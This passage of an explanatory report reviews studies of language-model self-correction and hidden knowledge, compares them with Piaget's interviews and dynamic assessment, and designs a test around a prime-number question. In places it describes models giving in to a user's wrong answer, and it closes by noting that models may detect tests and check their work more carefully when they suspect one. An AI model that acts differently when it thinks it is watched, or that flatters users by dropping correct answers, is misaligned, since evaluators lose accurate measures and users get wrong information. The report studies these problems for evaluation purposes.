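Tsui tested 14 open models that had no reasoning training and found an average blind spot of 64.5 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent. The table gives the average percentage of items that the models answered correctly.

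| Position of the error | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In the model's reply | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| In the model's reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| In the user's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |

"Wait" contains no information about the right answer, so the corrections in mathematics are good evidence that the models could solve many of these problems. The trivial questions are less informative, because half of them ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller, and a model that rejects one number has only the other left. Because every item contained an error, the experiment does not show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

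Models varied widely around the average. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6 per cent of the errors in its own reply, and Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4 per cent.

In an ordinary chat, the error stays in the model's reply and the user objects in a new message. Tsui did not test this arrangement or the effect of an objection. The blind spot therefore measures how often a model fails to correct itself unprompted, partway through a reply, on problems it can often solve.

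### Training and internal activity

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples that developers use to fine-tune chat models. These mostly show polished answers, so models are rarely trained on replies that make a mistake and then correct it. Tsui counted phrases that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on", in eight training datasets. In the five ordinary ones, the typical example contained none. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 per example, probably in part because reasoning texts are much longer.

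Tsui also tested this explanation by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. The model's blind spot shrank by 76 per cent. On school mathematics, it recovered from 36 per cent of the errors in its own reply, up from 2 per cent. Over 98 per cent of the examples were not about mathematics, so the model is unlikely to have learned the necessary arithmetic from them. However, part of the reduction occurred because the model became worse at correcting the user's errors. Its rate fell from 65 to 56 per cent, which narrowed the gap between the two rates.

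Tsui also looked for the difference inside the network. The method, called steering, has two steps:

1. Record the network's internal activity at the last token of the error, once with the error in the model's reply and once with it in the user's message, and average the difference over many items.
2. Subtract that difference while the model processes an error in its own reply, which makes its activity more like its activity for a user's error.

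At a moderate strength, steering raised Llama 3.1 8B's correction rate on school mathematics from 1.9 to 25.8 per cent. A change of the same size in a random direction left it at 1.9 per cent. This is good evidence that the model's handling of conversational roles was suppressing some corrections, though even with steering, the model corrected its own errors well under half as often as the user's. "Wait" barely moved the model's activity in the steering direction, so it seems to work in another way. Tsui ran the steering experiments on only two small models.

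### Errors the models made themselves

The 64.5 per cent figure comes from errors that Tsui planted, and models could solve most of the school problems when the error came from the user. A model's own mistakes are more likely to be on problems it cannot solve. Tsui therefore also collected mistakes three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own mistakes as if the user had made them. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of these mistakes.

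Tsui treats this range as a lower bound on activation failure, because a model can also fail to use what it knows in the user's version. Some of the corrections may also have occurred only because the model made a new attempt under a different prompt. For the other 90 per cent or so of the mistakes, the test cannot distinguish missing knowledge from knowledge the model did not use in either version.

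The results for planted errors prove that a model can fail to correct an error it is able to correct. They do not show that this is usually why chatbots don't correct their own mistakes, and the results for the models' own errors do not rule out that most of those mistakes reflect gaps in knowledge.

### Relabelling the error

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, ran a similar test on nine models. They planted a false claim in a model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and asked the model to check its reasoning and point out any wrong intermediate result. In other versions, they also repeated the claim word for word in a user message, a tool's output, or part of the system message labelled as memory.

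Repeating the claim under one of these labels made models much more likely to point out the error. In ten of 12 combinations of model and subject, the increase was statistically significant, and the most effective label raised the rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B pointed out 17 per cent of the arithmetic errors when the researchers only asked it to check, 43 per cent when the claim also appeared in a user message, and 70 per cent when it appeared as memory.

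Repeating a claim could help simply by drawing attention to it. As a control, the researchers repeated it inside the model's own reasoning, which raised Qwen's rate by only 7 points. Putting the claim in brackets or tags without assigning it to anyone raised the rate to between 33 and 40 per cent. Emphasis therefore explains some of the improvement, and the memory label added another 30 points. In a chat, a user who writes "You said that 5 × 16 is 96" similarly presents the claim in a new role, but also tells the model which claim to check.

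Chen and colleagues counted a correction only if the model explicitly rejected the false claim. When they scored the final answers instead, the labels made no significant difference. Models often recalculated the right value without mentioning the mistake. A model's failure to admit an error is therefore weak evidence that it does not know the right answer.

This is the main difference from Tsui's results, in which the position of the error had a large effect on the final answer. The most likely reason is that Chen and colleagues asked for a check in every version, including the one where the error was only in the model's own reasoning, whereas Tsui's models had to start correcting without being asked, after an answer that already looked finished.

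In both studies, models treated the same claim differently depending on where it appeared in the conversation. In a separate experiment by Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a planted false claim in its final answer 83 per cent of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3 per cent of the time when it came from elsewhere. A single instruction to trust the memory without checking was enough to raise the rate from 3.3 to 70 per cent.

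Chen and colleagues disagree with Tsui about the importance of "Wait", but both findings can be true because they put the word in different places. Chen and colleagues call it incidental because a user message beginning with "Wait" worked no better than one containing only the claim. Tsui put it in the model's reply, where it commits the model to reconsidering. Chen and colleagues also used only 30 problems per combination, all chosen because the model had previously failed to correct the error, so their percentages do not estimate rates in ordinary use.

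### Knowledge inside the network

Researchers can also look for knowledge that a model never expresses. *Inside-Out* defines how well a model knows a fact as the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer to a question in which the right answer scores higher. The scores can be external, based on the probabilities of the model's output, or internal, based on its hidden activity. For the internal scores, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses this activity to estimate whether an answer is right.

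One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, so Gemma 2 9B nearly always answered "BMW". The researchers paired each of two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of four wrong ones, giving eight pairs. When they scored answers by the model's probability of writing them, the right answer scored higher in three pairs. When they asked the model whether each answer was true and used the probability of "True" as the score, the right answer scored higher in five. With the probe, it scored higher in all eight.

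Across about 1,700 questions and three small models, the internal scores showed 40 per cent more knowledge on average than the best external ones. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama. As mentioned earlier, a model sometimes ranked the right answer first but never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. This happened on 9 per cent of the questions, so by this measure even 1,000 failures do not show that the knowledge is missing.

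It is less clear that a model can use what a probe detects. Picking the answer that the probe scored highest from the 1,000 attempts raised average accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 per cent if the researchers had added the right answer whenever it was missing. The further gain comes from questions where the probe scores the right answer highest once it is supplied, but the model did not produce that answer in 1,000 attempts.

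A probe can also detect something other than knowledge of the answer. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) distinguishes features of the question that any model could detect, such as its subject, from states specific to one model, such as whether it has recalled a fact. A probe that has learned which subjects are easy could predict when a model will answer correctly without detecting whether the model has recalled the fact.

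Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that much supposedly hidden knowledge is already visible in a model's output probabilities. They tested whether a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, could tell if 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96 per cent of the time. The output probabilities were nearly as informative, since the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was higher for the valid conclusion 89 per cent of the time. The model still answered "yes" to the invalid conclusions because "yes" was always more probable than "no".

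Raising the threshold at which a preference counted as "yes" increased accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Adding four worked examples to the prompt instead raised it to 82 per cent. The model could therefore use this knowledge, and a user could have elicited it without access to the model's internals.

A badly placed cut-off does not explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because ranking answers to the same question requires no cut-off. A more relevant finding from Villuri and colleagues is that, when models wrote their own answers, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. *Inside-Out* reduces the risk that a probe is relying on such features by comparing answers to the same question, but the probe could still respond to features that right answers tend to share.

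A probe sometimes finds little sign that the model knows the answer. When Villuri and colleagues asked where an ant would end up after a long series of moves on a grid, the probe scored the true position above a false one only 58 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. The model probably had not worked out the answer.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) provides a clearer example of unused information. When a model had output a wrong value, a probe recovered the right one 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent by chance. This shows that the information was present, but not that a user's objection would have made the model use it. If steering, adding "Wait" or giving a few worked examples changes the answer, that is better evidence of usable knowledge than a probe alone.

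### Correction before the answer

Reasoning models can revise an answer before showing it, so a benchmark score based only on final answers already includes the effect of self-correction, but we cannot tell from the score how large that effect is.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models recover from errors partway through a solution. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model introduced an error, and the first model continued as if it had written the whole text. In one problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour for her first 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for overtime. The inserted error changed 1.2 to 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B first calculated an overtime rate of $15, then went back to the problem's figure of 1.2 and changed the rate to $12.

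| Model | School problems solved normally | Solved after a planted error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% |

Command R7B could solve 88 per cent of these problems but rarely recovered from a planted error, so its failures to correct were very poor evidence of what it could do. R1's score fell by only 7 points. Training on reasoning seems to strengthen a tendency that ordinary models already have, which fits Tsui's finding that reasoning models have little or no blind spot. When Tsui added "Wait" to Qwen3-14B's replies with reasoning switched off, its average score rose from 12 to 87 per cent, slightly above the 84 per cent it reached with reasoning on.

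QwQ's ability to solve a problem after an error depended on whose text it was continuing. It solved only 24 per cent of the problems when the error was in a solution that another model had begun. Silver and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar style kept it from starting its usual checks.

If reasoning models already correct themselves, an extra request to do so should add little. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on its benchmark CorrectBench, correction methods often helped ordinary models but left DeepSeek-V3 close to its original scores on most tasks. The paper attributes this to correction that training had already built into the model.

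There is little evidence for that explanation. Tie and colleagues count DeepSeek-V3 as a reasoning model because its training drew on R1's reasoning, but Tsui classifies a version of it as an ordinary model and found that it had a blind spot. QwQ, which is a reasoning model by any definition, improved considerably on most tasks in CorrectBench.

A high starting score could also explain the lack of improvement. In one CorrectBench experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 40.8 per cent of its wrong answers and made 7.5 per cent of its right ones wrong. At those rates, a model that starts with 95 per cent of its answers right would gain about 2 points and lose about 7, so its score would fall even if it had corrected nothing before answering.

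### Whether written reflections change the answer

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "Wait, let me double-check", but these do not always lead to a correction. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, and treated everything after the first possible answer in a solution as reflection. Over 90 per cent of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used between 17 and 48 per cent of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

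R1's strong recovery in the planted-error test is consistent with this, because that test put the error in the middle of a solution, before the model had reached an answer, and Kang and colleagues did not count corrections made at that stage. *Oops, Wait* (2026) similarly distinguishes a "wait" that comes before an answer's probability jumps, when the model is still exploring, from one that comes afterwards, when it is usually double-checking.

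Kang and colleagues also found that training on solutions with more reflection improved accuracy mainly by making the first answer better. First answers were 3.75 points more accurate with the most reflective training set than with the least reflective one, while later corrections added only 0.3 points. Training on text that contains corrections may therefore make a model less likely to need to correct itself.

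*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) supports the same conclusion with more recent evidence. In over a million pieces of written reasoning, changes of approach were rare, did not become more common with training, and seldom improved accuracy. But when the researchers triggered a change while the model was uncertain, accuracy reliably improved. The models could evidently do better on some problems than they did when they reconsidered on their own.

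*Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested models on open-ended tasks. Reflection raised every model's pass rate, but 85 per cent of attempts after reflection repeated the original type of failure. In one case, o4-mini chose a well-known test question even while correctly stating that it must not copy existing ones.

### Why correction rates cannot rank models

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports that stronger models fix a smaller share of their own mistakes. Three models answered 500 of the more complex school mathematics problems, and Li asked them to check the solutions they had got wrong. In another test, the models could check and solve each problem again in up to three rounds.

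| Model | First answers right | Mistakes corrected after one request | Mistakes corrected in up to three rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 5 of 30 (16.7%) | 6 of 30 (20.0%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 45 of 168 (26.8%) | 114 of 168 (67.9%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148 (29.1%) | 90 of 148 (60.8%) |

The differences after one request could be due to chance. DeepSeek made only 30 mistakes, and its 95 per cent confidence interval, 6 to 35 per cent, overlaps with those of the other two models. The differences over three rounds are too large to be due to chance.

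Li argues that stronger models make deeper errors, reporting that calculation slips made up 62 per cent of GPT-3.5's mistakes but only 22 per cent of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's mistakes more often came from misreading the problem or faulty logic. This evidence is weak because each model classified its own errors. Claude 3 Haiku corrected 29 per cent of its wrong solutions but identified only 10 per cent as wrong, so many of its corrections probably came from solving the problem again without detecting a mistake.

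Comparing models by their correction rates can be misleading because each rate covers only the questions that model got wrong. Suppose two models both fail on the same 20 hard questions out of 100, and neither can fix those answers. The weaker model also makes careless mistakes on 20 easy questions and fixes them all when asked. It corrects half its mistakes while the stronger model corrects none, but both end with 80 right answers, and the stronger model had all 80 at the start. If developers trained the weaker model to avoid careless mistakes in its first answers, its correction rate would fall from 50 per cent to zero.

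Stronger models can also correct a larger share of their mistakes than weaker ones. In the test that used neutral requests to check answers to satisfiability problems, the strongest model corrected all its mistakes and the weakest only about half. Those answers were easy to check, so a stronger model could find its own errors more reliably. A high correction rate can therefore come from careless first answers or from good checking.

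Even when spoiled answers are counted along with corrected ones, the net effect of self-correction still depends on how many answers were right at the start. *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark in materials science, found that self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better across five models with reasoning off. Self-correction lowered scores by 2.6 per cent on easy questions but only 1.1 per cent on hard ones, where the models had fewer right answers to lose.

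In one version of their test, Silver and colleagues planted the same errors in every model's work, which makes comparisons fairer. R1 then solved 87 per cent of the school problems and Llama 3.3 70B solved 46 per cent. But planted errors may be easier to notice than a model's own, so the model that recovers best from them is not necessarily the best at finding its own mistakes.

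## How a conversation can be made into a controlled test

Many experiments on self-correction are conversations. In SycoLens, for example, Huang and Zhang replayed the same exchange with and without the user's objection and counted the results. A conversation can be a measurement if the examiner decides in advance what to say, says it whether or not the answer is right, and records every reply. Psychologists have worked for about a century on how to make conversations reliable tests, because the children they question may guess, play along or agree with the adult.

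### Piaget's clinical interview

The best-known method is the clinical interview, which the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget borrowed from psychiatry in *The Child's Conception of the World* (1929). He used it to find out what young children believe, because he thought a fixed questionnaire could distort their answers. For example, the question "What makes the sun move?" implies that something outside the sun moves it, but a child may have thought that the sun is alive and moves by itself. In a clinical interview, the examiner lets the child talk, forms a hypothesis about what the child thinks, and chooses further questions to test it.

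Piaget sorted children's answers into five kinds, which have close counterparts in a chatbot's replies to an objection.

| Piaget's term | What the child does | Nearest case with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at random | Says whatever comes to mind | A lucky guess |
| Romancing | Invents an answer without really believing it | A made-up explanation |
| Suggested conviction | Says what the question or the examiner suggests | Capitulation |
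| Liberated conviction | Works out an answer on the spot | Solving the problem after the objection |
| Spontaneous conviction | Gives an answer already formed | Recalling a fact it had failed to use |

An examiner can check whether an answer came only from suggestion by waiting a little and then suggesting something different. If it did, the person usually abandons it. When Piaget asked young children how the sun began, they said that people had made it, and they kept to this answer when he suggested otherwise.

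Piaget warned that this test can mislead in both directions. Some children change their minds about everything, so a change of mind reveals little about a particular answer. A child who is making up an answer resists contradiction and invents even more. Piaget therefore also asked about related matters and asked the same question in as many forms as possible. Tests of models need the same precautions, since some models, like Claude Opus 5, rarely adopt anyone's suggestion.

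In his later work, Piaget gave children objects to handle and made counterarguments a regular part of the interview. According to Ginsburg and Opper (1988), in *The Years 2 through 11*, children who have mastered a concept resist these arguments, while others tend to give way. But the examiner still adapted the questions to each child, and most psychologists outside Geneva do not use the method because they consider it insufficiently standardised. Ginsburg and Opper think this is a mistake, since a standard question is useless if the child doesn't understand it. Piaget also thought that examiners needed at least a year of daily practice, partly because it is so hard not to suggest answers.

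### How the examiner influences the answer

Repeating a question can change the answer even if the examiner suggests nothing. In one of Piaget's tasks, a child says whether two rows have the same number of counters, watches the examiner spread one row out, and answers the question again. According to JoVE, a journal of filmed experiments, critics have argued that the repetition makes children guess what the examiner expects.

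*Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow-Up Questions* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2020) tested a similar idea with four- and five-year-olds. Each child guessed which of two cups contained a sticker, and the experimenter asked, "Is that your final guess?" When the experimenter had looked inside the cups, 14 of 22 children switched, compared with 7 of 22 when the experimenter had not looked. In a second experiment, the figures were 12 of 18 and 6 of 18 respectively. The children could not know where the sticker was, so the difference must have come from what they thought the experimenter knew.

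The children's inference was reasonable. The researchers also studied recordings of mothers talking with young children at home. Among the 84 answers that drew a response and could be checked, mothers followed 35 per cent of the wrong ones with a neutral question, but only 8 per cent of the right ones. Models trained on human conversations may have learned the same pattern. If so, "Are you sure?" suggests to a model that it made a mistake, even when a script sends the question after every answer.

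*Evaluating autobiographical skills and their relationship with suggestibility in children* describes the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, psychologists' standardised version of the empty challenge. The examiner reads out a short story and 50 minutes later asks 20 questions about it, 15 of them leading. The examiner then says the participant has made some mistakes and asks all the questions again. The number of changed answers is the "Shift" score, which psychologists treat as a sign of suggestibility, not of memory. But the score counts every change, so it doesn't show whether the participant corrected a mistake or abandoned a right answer.

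### Dynamic assessment

In dynamic assessment, the examiner deliberately helps the learner and measures the effect of that help. The approach draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", which *E-gotsky* (Vainas, Bar-Ilan and colleagues, 2019) explains as what a learner can do with assistance but not alone.

*Does Dynamic Assessment Offer An Alternative Approach to Identifying Reading Disorder?* (Dixon, Oxley and Nash, 2022) describes two common formats of dynamic assessment. In one, the examiner tests the learner, teaches them and tests them again. In the other, called graduated prompts, the examiner gives a series of hints after each wrong answer, and the score takes into account how many hints the learner needs.

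Graduated prompts would work well for testing a chatbot. In the prime-number case, the prompts could be "Are you sure?", "One of your numbers is not prime", "8 is not prime" and finally the right answer. A user who gives several hints should note which one worked, since earlier hints give away less of the answer.

Dixon and colleagues report that critics find the concept vague, the procedure slow and the gains in score unreliable. A gain is the difference between two scores, so it contains the random errors of both. If each score is typically off by 5 points and the errors are independent, the gain is typically off by about 7. *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement* adds that feedback and teaching are hard to standardise.

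Dynamic tests can still be useful despite these problems. Dixon and colleagues reviewed 14 articles and found that dynamic tests helped predict which children would have a reading disorder, beyond what conventional tests could predict. Combining the two kinds of test sometimes worked better than using a dynamic test alone, which supports using conversations and benchmarks together.

Some dynamic tests also check for transfer, the ability to use what one has learned on a new problem. *Static and Dynamic Assessment of Intelligence in ADHD Subtypes* describes a test with seven learning problems and seven transfer problems. The transfer problems require the same rules plus a new one, so a child who has only memorised the answers to the learning problems will fail them. Children's scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.71 between tests a month apart.

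Transfer to a new problem means something different for a chatbot than for a child, who remembers the earlier help. Without a memory feature, a model in a new chat has no record of the earlier conversation, so the help cannot explain why it solves a new problem there. If it solves the problem in the same chat, it may have learned the method from the user.

### A model as the examiner

*LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to turn benchmark questions into interviews. GPT-4o first changed each question so that a memorised answer would no longer be correct. For example, a problem about eating 1 of 5 chocolates became one about eating *x* of them. When a model answered wrongly, GPT-4o gave feedback that became more specific with each round but did not reveal the answer. It then asked a follow-up question, such as how the model had reached a particular result.

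The table gives the percentage of right answers to 500 difficult mathematics problems.

| Model | First answer | After one round of feedback | After two rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 44.4 | 56.6 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.3 | 42.9 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.4 | 43.6 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.8 | 21.7 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 8.8 | 22.2 | 34.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.2 | 23.6 | 34.6 |

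Feedback changed the ranking, moving Llama 3.1 70B ahead of Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B from fourth place to last. A benchmark that scored only first answers would not have shown these changes.

Changing the questions also exposed memorisation. Kim and colleagues trained versions of a small model, OLMoE, on the test questions. On average, these versions answered 69 per cent of the original questions correctly but only 12 per cent of the changed ones. Versions that had not seen the test questions scored 8 per cent on the original questions and 5 per cent on the changed ones.

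The interviews do not show why the models improved. GPT-4o gave feedback only on answers it judged wrong, so the study did not measure how often models would abandon right answers. The study also had no control in which models tried again without feedback, so the gains combine the benefits of another attempt and of the hints.

Using a model as the examiner makes interviews cheap but introduces new errors. With GPT-4o as the examiner, Kim and colleagues judged 89.5 per cent of its changed questions, 85.8 per cent of its feedback and 93.8 per cent of its follow-up questions acceptable. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 73, 58 and 62 per cent. GPT-4o sometimes criticised correct parts of an answer, repeated the same feedback or treated the reference solution as the only valid one. A model that rightly ignored such criticism could appear unable to use feedback.

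A model's grading can also be inconsistent. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes the development of a Tamil language model, the same judge model graded the same replies to 100 test items four times. Even with its temperature set to zero, it judged 57, 46, 49 and 52 of the replies usable.

Some newer tests adapt to the model without relying on an examiner's judgement to choose the questions. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) starts with five pilot items, then selects up to 45 more based on its estimate of the model's ability. Its settings are the same in every experiment. *DepthCharge* (2026) describes an earlier adaptive method that needs up to 90 per cent fewer questions for the same precision.

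### A test for the prime-number question

Stoughton's question about primes that differ by 3 can become a controlled test of the claim that a model could already have answered correctly if it corrects itself after "Are you sure?" As in argument-based validity, each step tests an assumption behind that claim.

| Step | Rival explanation | Result that would count against knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Ask 60 similar questions | The model has memorised one answer | It succeeds with a difference of 3 but rarely with others |
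| Collect ten first answers to each | The second try was lucky | Corrections are no more common than right answers in fresh chats |
| Run a matched control | The model changes its answer whenever someone asks again | It corrects as many mistakes without the challenge |
| Challenge every answer | The user's objections reveal which answers are wrong | It gives up right answers as readily as wrong ones |
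| Supply a wrong answer | The model repeats what the user says | It usually adopts the wrong answer |
| Ask a new question in a fresh chat | The conversation supplied the method | It usually fails the new question |
| Fix the scoring beforehand | The researchers choose a favourable reading of the results | The results miss a threshold set in advance |

#### The questions and first answers

Each question asks for every pair of primes with a given odd difference. An odd difference means one of the primes is even, so it must be 2, and there is at most one pair. For example, the only pair with a difference of 21 is 2 and 23, while no pair has a difference of 23, because 25 is not prime. Half the questions have one pair and half have none. If the model answers that there is no pair, it must also give a factor that shows the larger number is not prime, which makes a lucky guess less likely.

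Current models would make few mistakes with numbers this small, so the researchers would use pilot questions to find numbers large enough that the model gets about half the answers wrong.

They then ask each question in ten separate chats, with settings that allow some randomness. The 600 first answers show how often the model succeeds without a challenge. Often the same question gets both right and wrong answers, which the researchers can compare as in SycoLens.

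#### The follow-ups

A script continues each chat in three separate copies. For a difference of 21, the messages could be:

- **Control:** "Please give your final answer."
- **Empty challenge:** "Are you sure? Please give your final answer."
- **Wrong answer supplied:** "I think it's 8 and 29. Please give your final answer."

The script must also set the same limit on the length of every reply. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that a challenge can make a model correct itself or give in, depending on how much it is allowed to write before answering. The researchers could run the test once with a short limit and once with a long one. If corrections appear only in the long replies, the model probably worked out the answer after the challenge.

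If the model's first answer was wrong, the script supplies a different wrong answer. A correct reply then differs from both answers in the conversation, so the model cannot have copied it from either. If the first answer was right, the script's wrong answer tests whether the model keeps it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) makes this kind of test stricter by using only questions that the model answers correctly even after the researchers swap the answer options. In the prime-number test, researchers could similarly analyze the questions the model got right all ten times as a separate group.

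#### The new questions

For each question about a difference, the researchers prepare a related question about a sum. For example, they pair "Which primes differ by 21?" with "Which two primes add up to 25?" Since 25 is odd, one prime must again be 2, so the other is 23. Both questions require the same facts, but the model has to use them differently.

The researchers ask each of these questions in ten fresh chats with any memory feature turned off. If the model's corrections came from knowledge it already had, it should usually answer the partners of the corrected questions correctly. The partner questions matter most for Stoughton's original question, because a model could have memorised the answer "2 and 5" without being able to solve similar problems.

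#### The scoring

A program can check the primes and factors, so no judge model is needed. An answer counts as right only if it contains every correct pair and no false ones, and a reply without a final answer counts as wrong. The program counts corrected mistakes and abandoned right answers separately. *SycEval* combines them in its overall rate, which *FIGS* (2026) also criticises.

The researchers publish these rules before running the test, along with the smallest difference they will count as evidence of knowledge. *Agaram 2.5B* took a similar precaution for one of its comparisons by writing the judge's instructions and computing a hash of them, a kind of digital fingerprint, before any of the replies existed. Any later change to the instructions would have changed the hash.

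The test requires 3,000 replies: 600 first answers, 1,800 replies to the follow-ups and 600 answers to the new questions. The table shows invented results for two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong answers corrected in the control | 15% | 15% |
| Wrong answers corrected after the empty challenge | 60% | 60% |
| Right answers abandoned in the control | 5% | 5% |
| Right answers abandoned after the empty challenge | 10% | 50% |
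| Right answers given up for the user's wrong one | 5% | 70% |
| Partners of corrected questions answered correctly | 85% | 20% |

A user who challenged only mistakes would see both models correct 60 per cent of them. But Model B abandoned right answers as readily as wrong ones when challenged, and it usually failed the related questions on its own. Its corrections are therefore poor evidence that it already had the knowledge, while Model A's are much better evidence.

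### What a user can do in four messages

An ordinary user can apply the most important controls in four messages:

1. Ask a question whose answer can be checked.
2. Write "Are you sure?", whether the answer is right or wrong, and give no hints.
3. Open a new chat, with memory turned off, and ask a similar question that has a different answer.
4. Write "Are you sure?" again, whatever the model answered.

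In the four-option example used to illustrate Bayes' rule, a mistake followed by a correction left a 26 per cent chance that the model knew the answer. If the model then answers a new four-option question correctly in the second chat, the estimate rises to 56 per cent, assuming that a model that knows the answer to one of the questions also knows the answer to the other.

The reply to the second "Are you sure?" is also evidence of whether the model knew the answer. Suppose a model that knows the answer keeps it 90 per cent of the time, while one that guessed keeps it half the time. The estimated probability that the model knew the answer then rises from 56 to 70 per cent if it keeps its right answer, and falls to 21 per cent if it abandons it.

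### What the full test leaves undecided

Even the full test measures only how often a model behaves in certain ways, so even if most of its corrections come from knowledge, a particular correction may still have been a lucky guess.

It is also hard to tell whether a model had the answer stored or worked it out after the challenge. Piaget had the same difficulty separating children's "spontaneous" convictions, which they already held, from "liberated" ones, which they worked out when questioned. He considered this distinction less important than excluding suggestion, because both kinds of answer come from the child's own thinking. But the distinction matters if the claim is that a model knew the answer all along.

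As Gwern's maxim implies, poor results would not prove that the model lacks the ability. Good results would apply most directly to questions about primes and would not show that the model's corrections on medical or historical questions are equally trustworthy.

Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures how well models can tell whether a conversation comes from a test or from real use. One of its questions is whether the exchange seems to have arisen naturally or been planned. A question about primes followed by a bare "Are you sure?" could easily look planned. If a model checks its work more carefully when it suspects a test, the test results will overstate how well it corrects itself in ordinary conversations.
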